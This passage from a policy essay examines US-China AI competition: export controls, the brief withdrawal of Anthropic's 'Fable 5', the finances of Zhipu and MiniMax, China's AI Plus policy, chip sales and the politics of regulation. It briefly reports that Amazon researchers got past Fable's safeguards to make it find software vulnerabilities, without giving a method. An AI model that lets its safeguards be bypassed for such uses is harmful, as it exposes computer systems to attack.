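| Measure | Finding | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | More than 700 million for Qwen by Graylin's count; Chinese models lead on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Asia Times) | Software can download the same model repeatedly, and one copy can serve a million people |
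| Derivative models | Over 180,000 built from Qwen by Graylin's count; more built on Chinese models than on American ones (Asia Times) | Many may be minor variations that hardly anyone uses |
| Phone defaults | Over 40 per cent of African smartphone users (America First Policy Institute) | Owners can ignore the default or install ChatGPT |
| Mentions in research papers | Similar rates among American and Chinese researchers (Jin and colleagues) | Researchers may study a model without relying on it |
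| Mentions in American patents | Almost none (Jin and colleagues) | Companies may use a Chinese model and not disclose it |

The 40 per cent figure for Africa is the only one given for use in a particular region, and it is the weakest. Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models into its phones in 2025. The figure appears to be Transsion's share of phones, so it would measure how many people have access to a Chinese model rather than how many use one.

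The contrast between papers and patents is more informative. Researchers can try any model they like, while a company applying for a patent has lawyers who worry about regulation and government contracts. Jin and colleagues think the patents understate how much American companies use Chinese models. They may well be right, but a supplier is at a disadvantage in selling to banks and ministries if its customers would rather not admit to using its product.

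American chip controls keep Huawei's chips in China, but they may also have helped these models improve and spread abroad. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers made more copies of open language-model software to work on in the weeks around major American policy announcements. The increase was about twelve times as large as among American developers. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the increase, and Chinese policy had favoured open-source software since well before 2022.

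### Malaysia and other contests

Complete packages should be the best test of the two views, because buyers must weigh everything at once. CNAS reports that Huawei and Alibaba sell an "AI in a box", advertised as combining Huawei's chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models, for customers with little technical expertise. China also promotes its AI through its embassies. A study cited by the America First Policy Institute found that over 10 per cent of the embassies' announcements in 2025 concerned AI cooperation, up from 2 per cent in 2022.

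Direct contests between a Chinese and an American offer are hard to find. The clearest is in Malaysia, which was considering Huawei's chips in September for a $494 million national AI project, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026). Malaysia doesn't appear to have announced a choice. The chips' speed can't have been the attraction, so Malaysia must have had another reason to consider them, such as price, a wish to avoid depending on one country, or the hope of a better American offer.

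The United States may since have made Huawei's offer more attractive by extending its chip licence rule to Malaysia in November. A government that wants to own its data centre may prefer a slower chip that it is sure to get. Huawei would still need spare chips, but $494 million is small enough that it might find them for a customer it particularly wanted.

Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company relies on Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service because it is fast, capable and inexpensive. Airbnb is American and could have bought any American model, so it evidently didn't think this job needed the best model.

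The data-centre plan in El Salvador suggests that financing can decide a contest before anyone compares models. The America First Policy Institute cites an estimate that each dollar of support from the Export-Import Bank adds $4.50 to American exports, though this covers all kinds of goods and AI may be different. China has much more experience of using finance to win exports, having spent over $1 trillion on its Belt and Road projects between 2013 and 2023.

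GPPi expects the export programme to concentrate on large markets where Chinese technology companies are already established, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. It also notes that earlier American pressure on countries to reject Chinese 5G equipment had mixed results, even though Huawei was the only serious target. We will know much more if Brazil and Kenya publish their reasons for choosing a supplier.

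### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Amazon's researchers then got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted the administration. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the department imposed this requirement through a private letter to one company. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign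 employees too.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June, the department let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers could use Fable again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

It isn't clear that Fable was too capable for the US government to let foreigners use it. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is right, the order stopped foreign customers from using Claude for something they could still do with a free Chinese model. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that this is why the restriction was hard to sustain.

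But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem. It also claims that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and officials may have worried that a better trick would make Fable as dangerous as Mythos.

There are other explanations for the export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue.

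The restriction seems to have been about more than a quarrel with one company, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed to let officials screen the model's users (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). Nobody placed such limits on either company's older models. So a model's capability seems to have affected whether foreigners could buy it, even if it wasn't the only reason.

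The customers who most need a frontier model are therefore the most likely to lose access to it. A bank looking for vulnerabilities in its software has good reason to prefer Mythos to Kimi, but Mythos's skill at finding them also makes officials want to control it. A firm that uses AI to answer complaints doesn't need Mythos and is unlikely to lose access to the AI it uses.

### Does it matter to buyers?

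Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the order undermined the administration's export policy. He told Axios that the government's willingness to cut foreign users off from America's best models showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An unnamed industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

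Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state for economic affairs, defended the restrictions in an interview, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026). He said that the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and that it had worked out how to release the models safely.

Helberg's defence gives allies a reason to accept some restrictions, but an allied government that agrees Mythos is dangerous can still object to losing access overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Helberg's case would be stronger if the government had promised notice, or exempted hospitals and power companies in allied countries.

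Several foreign politicians drew the lesson that Ball feared. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it is never a good idea to have only one option. The European Union had begun trying to depend less on foreign technology before the order. In India, Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* argued that the United States had moved from controlling the chips used to build AI to controlling who may use AI.

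Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios that the risk of losing access is "a big advantage to open models", since nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded. A simple calculation shows how large this advantage might be. Suppose a Danish insurer gains $100,000 a day from the best American model and would gain $90,000 from an open-weight model on its own servers. In a year when it loses the American model for 18 days and has no replacement, it gains

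347 × $100,000 = $34.7 million,

compared with 365 × $90,000 = $32.9 million from the open-weight model. It should still choose the American one. The open-weight model becomes the better sole choice only if the American one is unavailable for more than about 36 days a year.

The insurer does better still if it uses the American model and keeps the open-weight one in reserve, gaining $36.3 million minus the cost of maintaining the reserve. These numbers are invented, but they support a prediction by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese models would make "an attractive back-up" for some uses. American developers lose few sales to a back-up at first, but having one makes the customer more ready to leave later. For a power company that relies on AI to repel attacks, however, one day without it could cost more than a year's savings.

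Customers' behaviour since June fits this fairly well. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, though more slowly. The slowdown had several other possible causes, and the revenue total doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service more than doubled between June and its one-day record in August. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and customers could have switched to it for its quality or price.

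The June restriction was also a mild test of trust. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a business on it, and Anthropic's older models remained available. We would learn much more about trust from a restriction on a model that a country's hospitals had used for a year.

Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, suggested to Axios that the order might be a one-off. That became harder to believe in October, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). If officials use export controls to discipline American companies, foreign customers can lose access to a model because of a dispute that doesn't involve them.

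### How large a lead does an exporter need?

When a government delays foreign sales of its best models, its developers lose part of their lead abroad. Suppose American models are four months ahead of the alternatives. An 18-day delay would reduce the lead abroad to about three and a half months. Holding back every new model for three months would reduce it to one month.

American developers could restore the larger exportable lead by getting six and a half months ahead at home. This would take more frontier spending, so a government that insisted on both tight control and a clear lead abroad would give its developers a reason to race harder. This calculation assumes Chinese developers keep improving at the same rate. They might slow down if they can't train on a restricted model's answers, which would restore some of the lead without extra American spending.

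The delay could also weaken the motive to race, because a developer that expects officials to block its next model abroad has less to gain from foreign customers by building it. But development continued in June. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that keeping Fable from the public probably sped up research slightly by freeing resources, and that no laboratory could risk pausing. He also cites a report that a more capable version of Mythos had already finished training.

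A government could instead accept a smaller lead abroad. GPPi thinks the United States can gain from exporting unrestricted AI even while it restricts frontier AI. Whether that works depends on what the country is selling. The table gives my reading of the evidence, which is most limited for government packages.

| Market | What an exporter appears to need |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips that are good enough, in large numbers; no particular model |
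| Finding and fixing serious software flaws | A model at or very near the frontier, and permission to sell it |
| Long coding tasks | A model within a few months of the best, with extra sales for the leader |
| Customer service and routine office work | A cheap, reliable model, which can be well behind the best |
| Models that customers run themselves | One of the best open-weight models, even if closed ones are months ahead |
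| Complete packages for governments | Finance, available chips and assurances about control, probably with a model that is only close to the frontier |

Most of these markets don't require the most capable model, which supports the claim that competing on adoption is separate from the race to build frontier AI. But to stay a few months behind the leader, an exporter has to improve as fast as the leader does. If it releases nothing for a year, a four-month lag becomes sixteen months.

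A country can stay close to the leader for less money than the leader spends, by using published methods and learning from the answers of the leader's models. A country that aims only to stay close therefore puts less money into the frontier race than one that aims to win it. Its costs stay this low only while someone else pays to develop the leading models.

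## Does China's adoption policy feed its own frontier laboratories?

Advocates of an adoption strategy usually point to China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an American bet on frontier capability with a Chinese bet on deployment at scale. The separation claim should hold in China if it holds anywhere, because the government promotes AI in every industry and has announced no programme to build AGI. China has developers only months behind the frontier, and two of them now publish financial accounts, so we can check whether wider use is paying for their research.

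### The AI Plus policy

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its opinions on "AI Plus" in August 2025. They cover science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The main numerical target is for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

Smart devices include phones, computers, cars, household appliances and wearables with AI built in. China could therefore get a long way towards the target as people replace their old phones. But a phone that runs its own small model earns a frontier developer almost no money. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's version of the plan, brings the 70 per cent target forward to 2026 and aims for 80 per cent in 2027.

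The government also plans to select 1,000 benchmark manufacturing enterprises, according to the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It wants three to five general-purpose large models to be deeply applied in factories. If officials steer manufacturers towards so few models, the developers of those models will gain far more than they would if customers were spread across dozens of suppliers.

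The State Council's policy tools include government procurement, long-term state investment, a national computing network, sites for testing new applications, and AI education at every level. Universities may also give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

Some of the instruments support frontier development directly. The State Council calls for new model architectures, more efficient training, better Chinese AI chips and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. AGI is not one of its targets, but a developer trying to build AGI would want all of these. AI Plus is closer to Kahl and Mitre's advice than to Ding's, because it funds some frontier work directly and not only as a side effect of adoption.

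### Does China adopt AI faster?

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys and finds that they contradict one another.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83 per cent | 65 per cent |
| McKinsey, March 2025: AI use overall | 56 per cent (Greater China) | 57 per cent (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4 per cent | 26.3 per cent |

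The surveys conflict partly because they count different things. A company can count as using AI because one department does, even if most of its staff never touch it. So China could have more firms trying AI than the United States but a smaller share of people using it. Because China's population is so large, Microsoft's percentages still imply about 150 million users there and 58 million in the United States.

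None of the surveys can show whether AI Plus works, because two came out before the policy existed and the third came out only three months after it.

China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States. But it may be ahead in the kinds of automation that earn frontier developers the least, since a robot that welds car doors doesn't need a frontier model. CSIS also notes that Chinese firms make relatively little use of cloud computing, which is how most laboratories sell their models.

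### What customers pay Zhipu and MiniMax

Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In testimony to Congress for Brookings, Kyle Chan compared this with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The four American companies that planned $650 billion of capital spending for 2026 would each spend, on average, about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

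Alibaba can also pay for models with money from its shopping business, as Google can with money from advertising, so we can't tell much from its plans about what AI customers contribute. Zhipu and MiniMax are more useful examples because they sell little except AI. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes language models and a video generator called Hailuo. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

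The table uses Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), with Anthropic's figures for comparison. The amounts per dollar come from simple division.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million | $16.29 billion |
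| Left from each dollar after serving customers | 26 cents | 18 cents | 85 cents |
| Research spending per dollar of revenue | $2.23 | $2.55 | At least $0.36, compute only |
| The same a year earlier | $8.35 | $4.09 | At least $1.03, compute only |

Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold from a year earlier, and MiniMax's grew nearly fourfold. But neither company's gross profit covered its sales and administrative costs, so investors and lenders in effect paid for all the research. MiniMax met its cash needs mainly by raising money. Zhipu raised money by listing its shares, and its bank loans grew from 690 million to 2.2 billion yuan in six months.

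Vouchers for Chinese manufacturers would therefore give Zhipu little to spend on research. If they brought it another 1 billion yuan of cloud sales, more than its revenue for the half-year, Zhipu would have 246 million yuan left after serving those customers, at its cloud profit margin of 24.6 per cent. That would fund about three weeks of research.

Sales growth probably helps Zhipu more by encouraging investors. *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (Liu, 2026) reports that Zhipu's shares rose 32 per cent on 1 April, to almost eight times their listing price, after the company reported its annual results. The shares rose even though the annual loss of 4.7 billion yuan was larger than analysts had expected and revenue fell short of their forecasts (China Daily, 2026). The higher share price makes it cheaper for Zhipu to raise money, as it did for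 Anthropic.

### Did AI Plus bring in the customers?

Nearly all of Zhipu's growth came from cloud services, especially for coding. Its sales of models that large companies and public institutions run on their own computers fell by a fifth, but they would probably have risen if AI Plus were behind the growth. However, Zhipu was deliberately moving away from this older business, and some of its customers switched to the cloud, so public institutions might be buying more than the fall in sales suggests.

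Zhipu's managers credit better models for the company's revenue growth, telling shareholders that every sharp rise came after an improvement in capability that made new tasks possible. They have an obvious reason to say this, since they are asking investors to fund more research, but the growth in coding fits their account.

MiniMax earned 61 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China, and AI Plus can't explain much of that share. Its mainland sales rose from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, faster than its sales elsewhere, and the policy may have helped. But foreign customers still accounted for more than half of the added revenue.

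The link between sales and research could strengthen quickly. Zhipu's cloud business had roughly no margin a year earlier, and Zhipu now has 26 cents of each dollar of revenue left after serving customers. Anthropic had 12 cents left in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents within a year. But Zhipu would have to repeat that improvement with far less revenue, while competitors try to undercut its prices.

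### Experiments and final training runs

Most research money pays for work that never becomes a product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the two companies' listing documents to find what each spent on research compute over a year. They then estimated what it cost to train the models each company released, based on the amount of calculation, the likely efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them.

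Zhipu spent about $216 million on research compute, 12.3 per cent of it on final training runs. MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6 per cent of it on final runs. OpenAI's comparable share in 2024 was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. All three companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never released.

A developer that follows the leaders should be able to skip many of their failed experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Zhipu's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends on one video model, which accounts for about 40 per cent of its estimated final training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs would be at least 12.2 per cent, about the same as Zhipu's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion.

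Final training runs account for a small share of spending on research compute, so watching only for giant runs would miss most of adoption policy's effect on the labs. If AI Plus enabled Zhipu to spend another $10 million on research compute, perhaps only $1.2 million would go to a final run. The other $8.8 million would still help Zhipu learn how to build a better model.

### Why free models earn little

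American developers earn far more from the use of their models than Chinese developers do, and Brookings attributes this to the American companies keeping most of their best models closed. The developer of an open-weight model has to recover the cost of research, but a cloud company that hosts the same model doesn't. Suppose it costs 60 cents to process a million tokens and a rival host charges 70 cents. The developer can't charge much more than that, so it earns about 10 cents per million tokens. At that margin, Zhipu would have to process about 3,170 trillion tokens to cover the $317 million it spent on research in the first half of 2026.

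That is a large number even for a popular model. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu tested it under another name on two platforms, where it processed over 62 trillion tokens in six days. At that pace, it would take about ten months to cover six months of research with a margin of 10 cents.

A company that releases open weights can still have a good cloud business. Zhipu's average price for access to its models roughly doubled between January and late August 2026, while use rose more than 40-fold. Many customers lack the chips or engineers to run a large model themselves, and some will pay for a subscription to a finished coding tool. Alibaba also earns money from Qwen's users through its cloud, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes signs that the company is moving towards closed releases. That would make sense if free downloads weren't bringing in enough paying customers.

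The state could cover the gap with grants, investment or cheap computing, but little of this is visible in Zhipu's accounts. Companies often report grants under "other income". Zhipu's other income was only 41 million yuan in the half-year, and the company attributes the increase mainly to interest on bank deposits. The state could still support Zhipu in less visible ways, such as low rent on chips or loans from state-owned banks.

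State support can also make an industry less able to pay for research. China usually subsidises whole sectors, and competition for the subsidies is mostly local. CSIS says this keeps many firms fighting for the same customers, and reports that profits in electric vehicles fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Something similar may be starting in AI. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are cutting prices and racing to launch new models. Lower prices help the government get more people using AI, but they leave each laboratory with less money to develop its next model.

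### Beijing's aims and the laboratories' aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers there doubted AGI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies were racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

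The government's public position had not obviously changed by the summer of 2026. Jin and colleagues quote Xi Jinping calling for open-source development, cooperation and sharing at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. But Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest five-year plan that the country may begin to push harder for AGI.

Chinese companies are more open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of reaching it, and Zhipu sets a higher standard than most American definitions do, describing AGI as the sum of human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. Zhipu also wants each GLM model to help train the next, and reports that GLM-5.3 has already helped engineers speed up the software that runs the company's models.

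Zhipu connects this aim to adoption with a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale.

Taken literally, the formula means the same gain in intelligence is worth 40 times as much when customers use 40 times as many tokens. It is a slogan for shareholders, not an estimate, but it describes the incentive in Tullock's contest, where a bigger market gives developers more reason to improve their models. Zhipu also expects its customers' work to supply tasks and data for training.

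Both readings of China can therefore be right. Officials can want AI in every factory for economic growth, while the company that supplies it hopes to use the proceeds to build AGI. So far, those proceeds have been small. Zhipu's research spending grew much more slowly than its revenue, rising by 34 per cent in a year when revenue rose by 400 per cent.

### When demand can't buy more chips

An American developer that runs short of compute can usually order more. In an earlier example, customers took 20 units of compute from a developer's researchers, but the researchers eventually gained because the extra demand led the developer to expand. If export controls prevent a Chinese developer from expanding, its researchers are left with 40 units instead of 60. A successful adoption policy then slows frontier research.

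China is somewhere between these cases. American controls stop it from buying the most advanced chips and the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make them. China's chipmakers instead pass each wafer through older machines several times, which spoils more of the chips and makes the rest more expensive. According to Brookings, they hope to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within a year or two.

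Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Chinese developers can partly compensate by training on American models' answers, which may let them reach a similar level with several times less compute. Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage, and quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

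Domestic chips ease the limit somewhat. Zhipu says it now serves customers from a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips and has cut its cost per token by 80 per cent since the start of 2026. Long documents are still difficult because the chips have too little memory. Any imported chips that Zhipu no longer needs for customers can go to researchers.

The Chinese chips may also become useful for training. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 for another month after its initial run, without making the model larger. Much of this extra training was reinforcement learning on long tasks. The new model completed over 50 per cent more tasks in the company's own coding test. Chips that serve customers can do much of this kind of training, though Zhipu hasn't said that it used them for GLM-5.3.

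### Should the United States sell China chips?

The American government has changed its position more than once on which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Supporters of sales point to the revenue lost to export restrictions. Jin and colleagues recount that Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory of the H20, which it had designed for Chinese customers, when the government required licences for the chip. Supporters also argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will remain dependent on an American supplier.

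Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had about 41 per cent. This fits the warning that export controls create competitors. However, Beijing was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls and would probably have continued with or without Nvidia's chips.

Opponents reply that the chips help to build rival frontier models. The best example is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American restrictions. A promise to use imported chips only for AI Plus wouldn't stop them from helping frontier training, because a cloud company could serve factories with the new chips and free the ones it already had to train a model.

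The revenue argument for selling chips to China is weak if the goal is American leadership at the frontier. Nvidia probably doesn't need the money for research, and while chips are scarce, selling them to China leaves fewer for American laboratories. The argument about dependence is better, but dependence takes longer to have an effect. Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

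Someone who expects AGI within a few years therefore has good reason to oppose the sales, while those who expect the competition to last decades have more reason to allow them. This is a problem for a strategist who favours competing on adoption but wants to avoid fuelling the frontier race. Keeping China dependent on American chips might make sense in a long competition, but it would also remove the main obstacle that keeps Chinese demand for AI from feeding frontier training there.

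In late 2026, Huawei still couldn't make enough chips even for China, and Zhipu described the worldwide compute shortage as persistent. Adoption and frontier research in China are separate partly because the laboratories can't get enough chips and earn little from each sale. Neither condition is part of the adoption strategy, and the State Council is trying to end the chip shortage.

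## Does wide adoption make frontier development harder to restrain?

Adoption can fuel the frontier race through politics even if no money from it reaches a laboratory. In the first voucher example, small manufacturers came to rely on AI and then helped developers defeat a limit on large training runs. A government might also be afraid to slow AI down once economic growth and share prices depend on it. And if a rival government sees exports and data centres as preparation for dominance, it may refuse to restrain its own developers.

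### Do the people who use AI oppose limits?

AI companies and their investors have cited competition with China to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The state's governor vetoed the bill.

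Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, then fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from donors including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. People who had made money from AI therefore funded both sides, and the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

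The combined $117 million is about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Donors this rich didn't need another government adoption programme to pay for their campaigns, but adoption could give them allies. A senator who ignores a software investor may listen to a hospital director who says that a limit would harm patients.

There is little sign of such allies so far. The prominent donors in 2026 were developers, technology investors and safety advocates, not hospitals or manufacturers. Regions that host data centres didn't rally behind the industry either. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown defeated Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, two centres of the building boom, after campaigning on voters' unease about the facilities. Democrats did well across much of the country, though, so data centres may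 explain only part of these victories.

Users may also have less to lose from a limit on frontier development than their dependence on AI suggests. Suppose a hospital saves $10 million a year with today's Claude and expects next year's model to save it $11 million. A ban on AI would cost the hospital $10 million a year, but a one-year delay to the next model would cost it only $1 million. Dependence on existing AI is therefore a much weaker obstacle to delaying the next training run than to switching off current models. Software companies that expect large gains from each new model have more reason than the hospital to object to a delay.

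Exporters are a better example of a group that resists limits. Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies like Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tighter export controls, and that Nvidia called the controls "misguided". These controls are among the few policies that hold back frontier development in China. An adoption strategy that makes exports a larger business will enlarge the lobby against the controls. However, Nvidia had many Chinese customers, and therefore a reason to oppose controls, long before the American AI Exports Program existed.

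### How much does American growth depend on AI?

Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives estimates for two quarters by three Federal Reserve economists, who explain their method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The consultancy Capital Economics gave CBS News another estimate for *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). The highest estimate comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

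| Estimate | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 |
| Capital Economics | 2025, with a similar forecast for 2026 | 0.3 |
| Slok | "Recent" growth | 1.3 |

In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent, so by Soto and colleagues' estimate AI provided about a third of that. (CBS News says that AI spending made up roughly 20 per cent of American GDP, but it must mean 20 per cent of the growth. The economy produces over $30 trillion a year, and the largest cloud companies expect to spend about $800 billion.)

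Imports explain why the first two estimates are so far apart. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the imported chips and servers that fill American data centres. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending added about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth, and imports took away 0.61. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, according to the first official estimate in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). If American companies bought fewer chips, much of the lost production would be in foreign factories.

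The effect on the United States would be even smaller if other industries made up for the lost activity. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* points out that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in some places can't find construction workers. Some of the people now building data centres would presumably move to other construction projects.

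A fall in share prices would do more damage than a fall in AI spending. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that extra spending by people who have grown richer from shares is adding about 0.5 percentage points to growth this year. He estimates that if the S&P 500 lost a fifth of its value, that boost would become a drag of the same size, a difference of one point. His colleague Vicky Redwood estimates that a 10 per cent annual fall in AI spending would directly take only about 0.1 points off growth. A fall in the market would also put lenders at risk, because they have financed so many of the chips.

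A limit on frontier training might not cause such a fall. Chipmakers would sell less, but developers all bound by the same limit would save on research and could sell each model for longer, whereas now the best model leads for about seven weeks. Their profits might rise for a while. Still, a finance minister who can't predict how investors would react may be unwilling to risk a limit.

This dependence comes mostly from investment made in the hope of adoption, since adoption itself is still shallow. Soto and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that even where many firms report using AI, they use it lightly. If AI companies earned more from useful everyday work, their share prices would depend less on hopes for the next model, and a government could slow frontier development at less risk to the economy. The opposite could also happen if investors took the higher earnings as a reason to fund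 a bigger building boom.

A government might also promote AI adoption to sustain the boom in data-centre construction. Brown expects construction to slow anyway, because he thinks AI companies are very unlikely to reach roughly $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, the amount that would justify current spending. Officials who feared that a slowdown would hurt economic growth could buy more AI services to make up the shortfall in revenue.

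### How rivals read an export drive

American officials describe AI exports as a race. In July 2026, David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing on the export programme that "This is a race America has to win" and that the United States had to finish ahead of China, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He was talking about sales rather than the development of frontier models.

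One incident shows how such language might weaken restraint in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its action plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Much of the plan is about spreading American technology, so an adoption policy may have hurt the case for caution in a rival country. But this is one remark, and the participant was objecting to the plan's language, which the administration could have changed without changing the policy.

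No official Chinese response to the export programme appears to be public. China's best-known reactions to American export policy were mainly to what the United States refused to sell, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would react if American companies won more customers in Brazil or Kenya.

China's stated plans have changed only slightly. Its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and notes that the government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, which a state project to build AGI would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

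The evidence is better for a reaction in the other direction. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took it as a challenge, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI later rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. China's plan aimed at leadership in research as well as wide use, so the Americans weren't reacting to adoption alone. Companies that hoped to sell AI to the Pentagon also encouraged them.

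### The race story as a sales pitch

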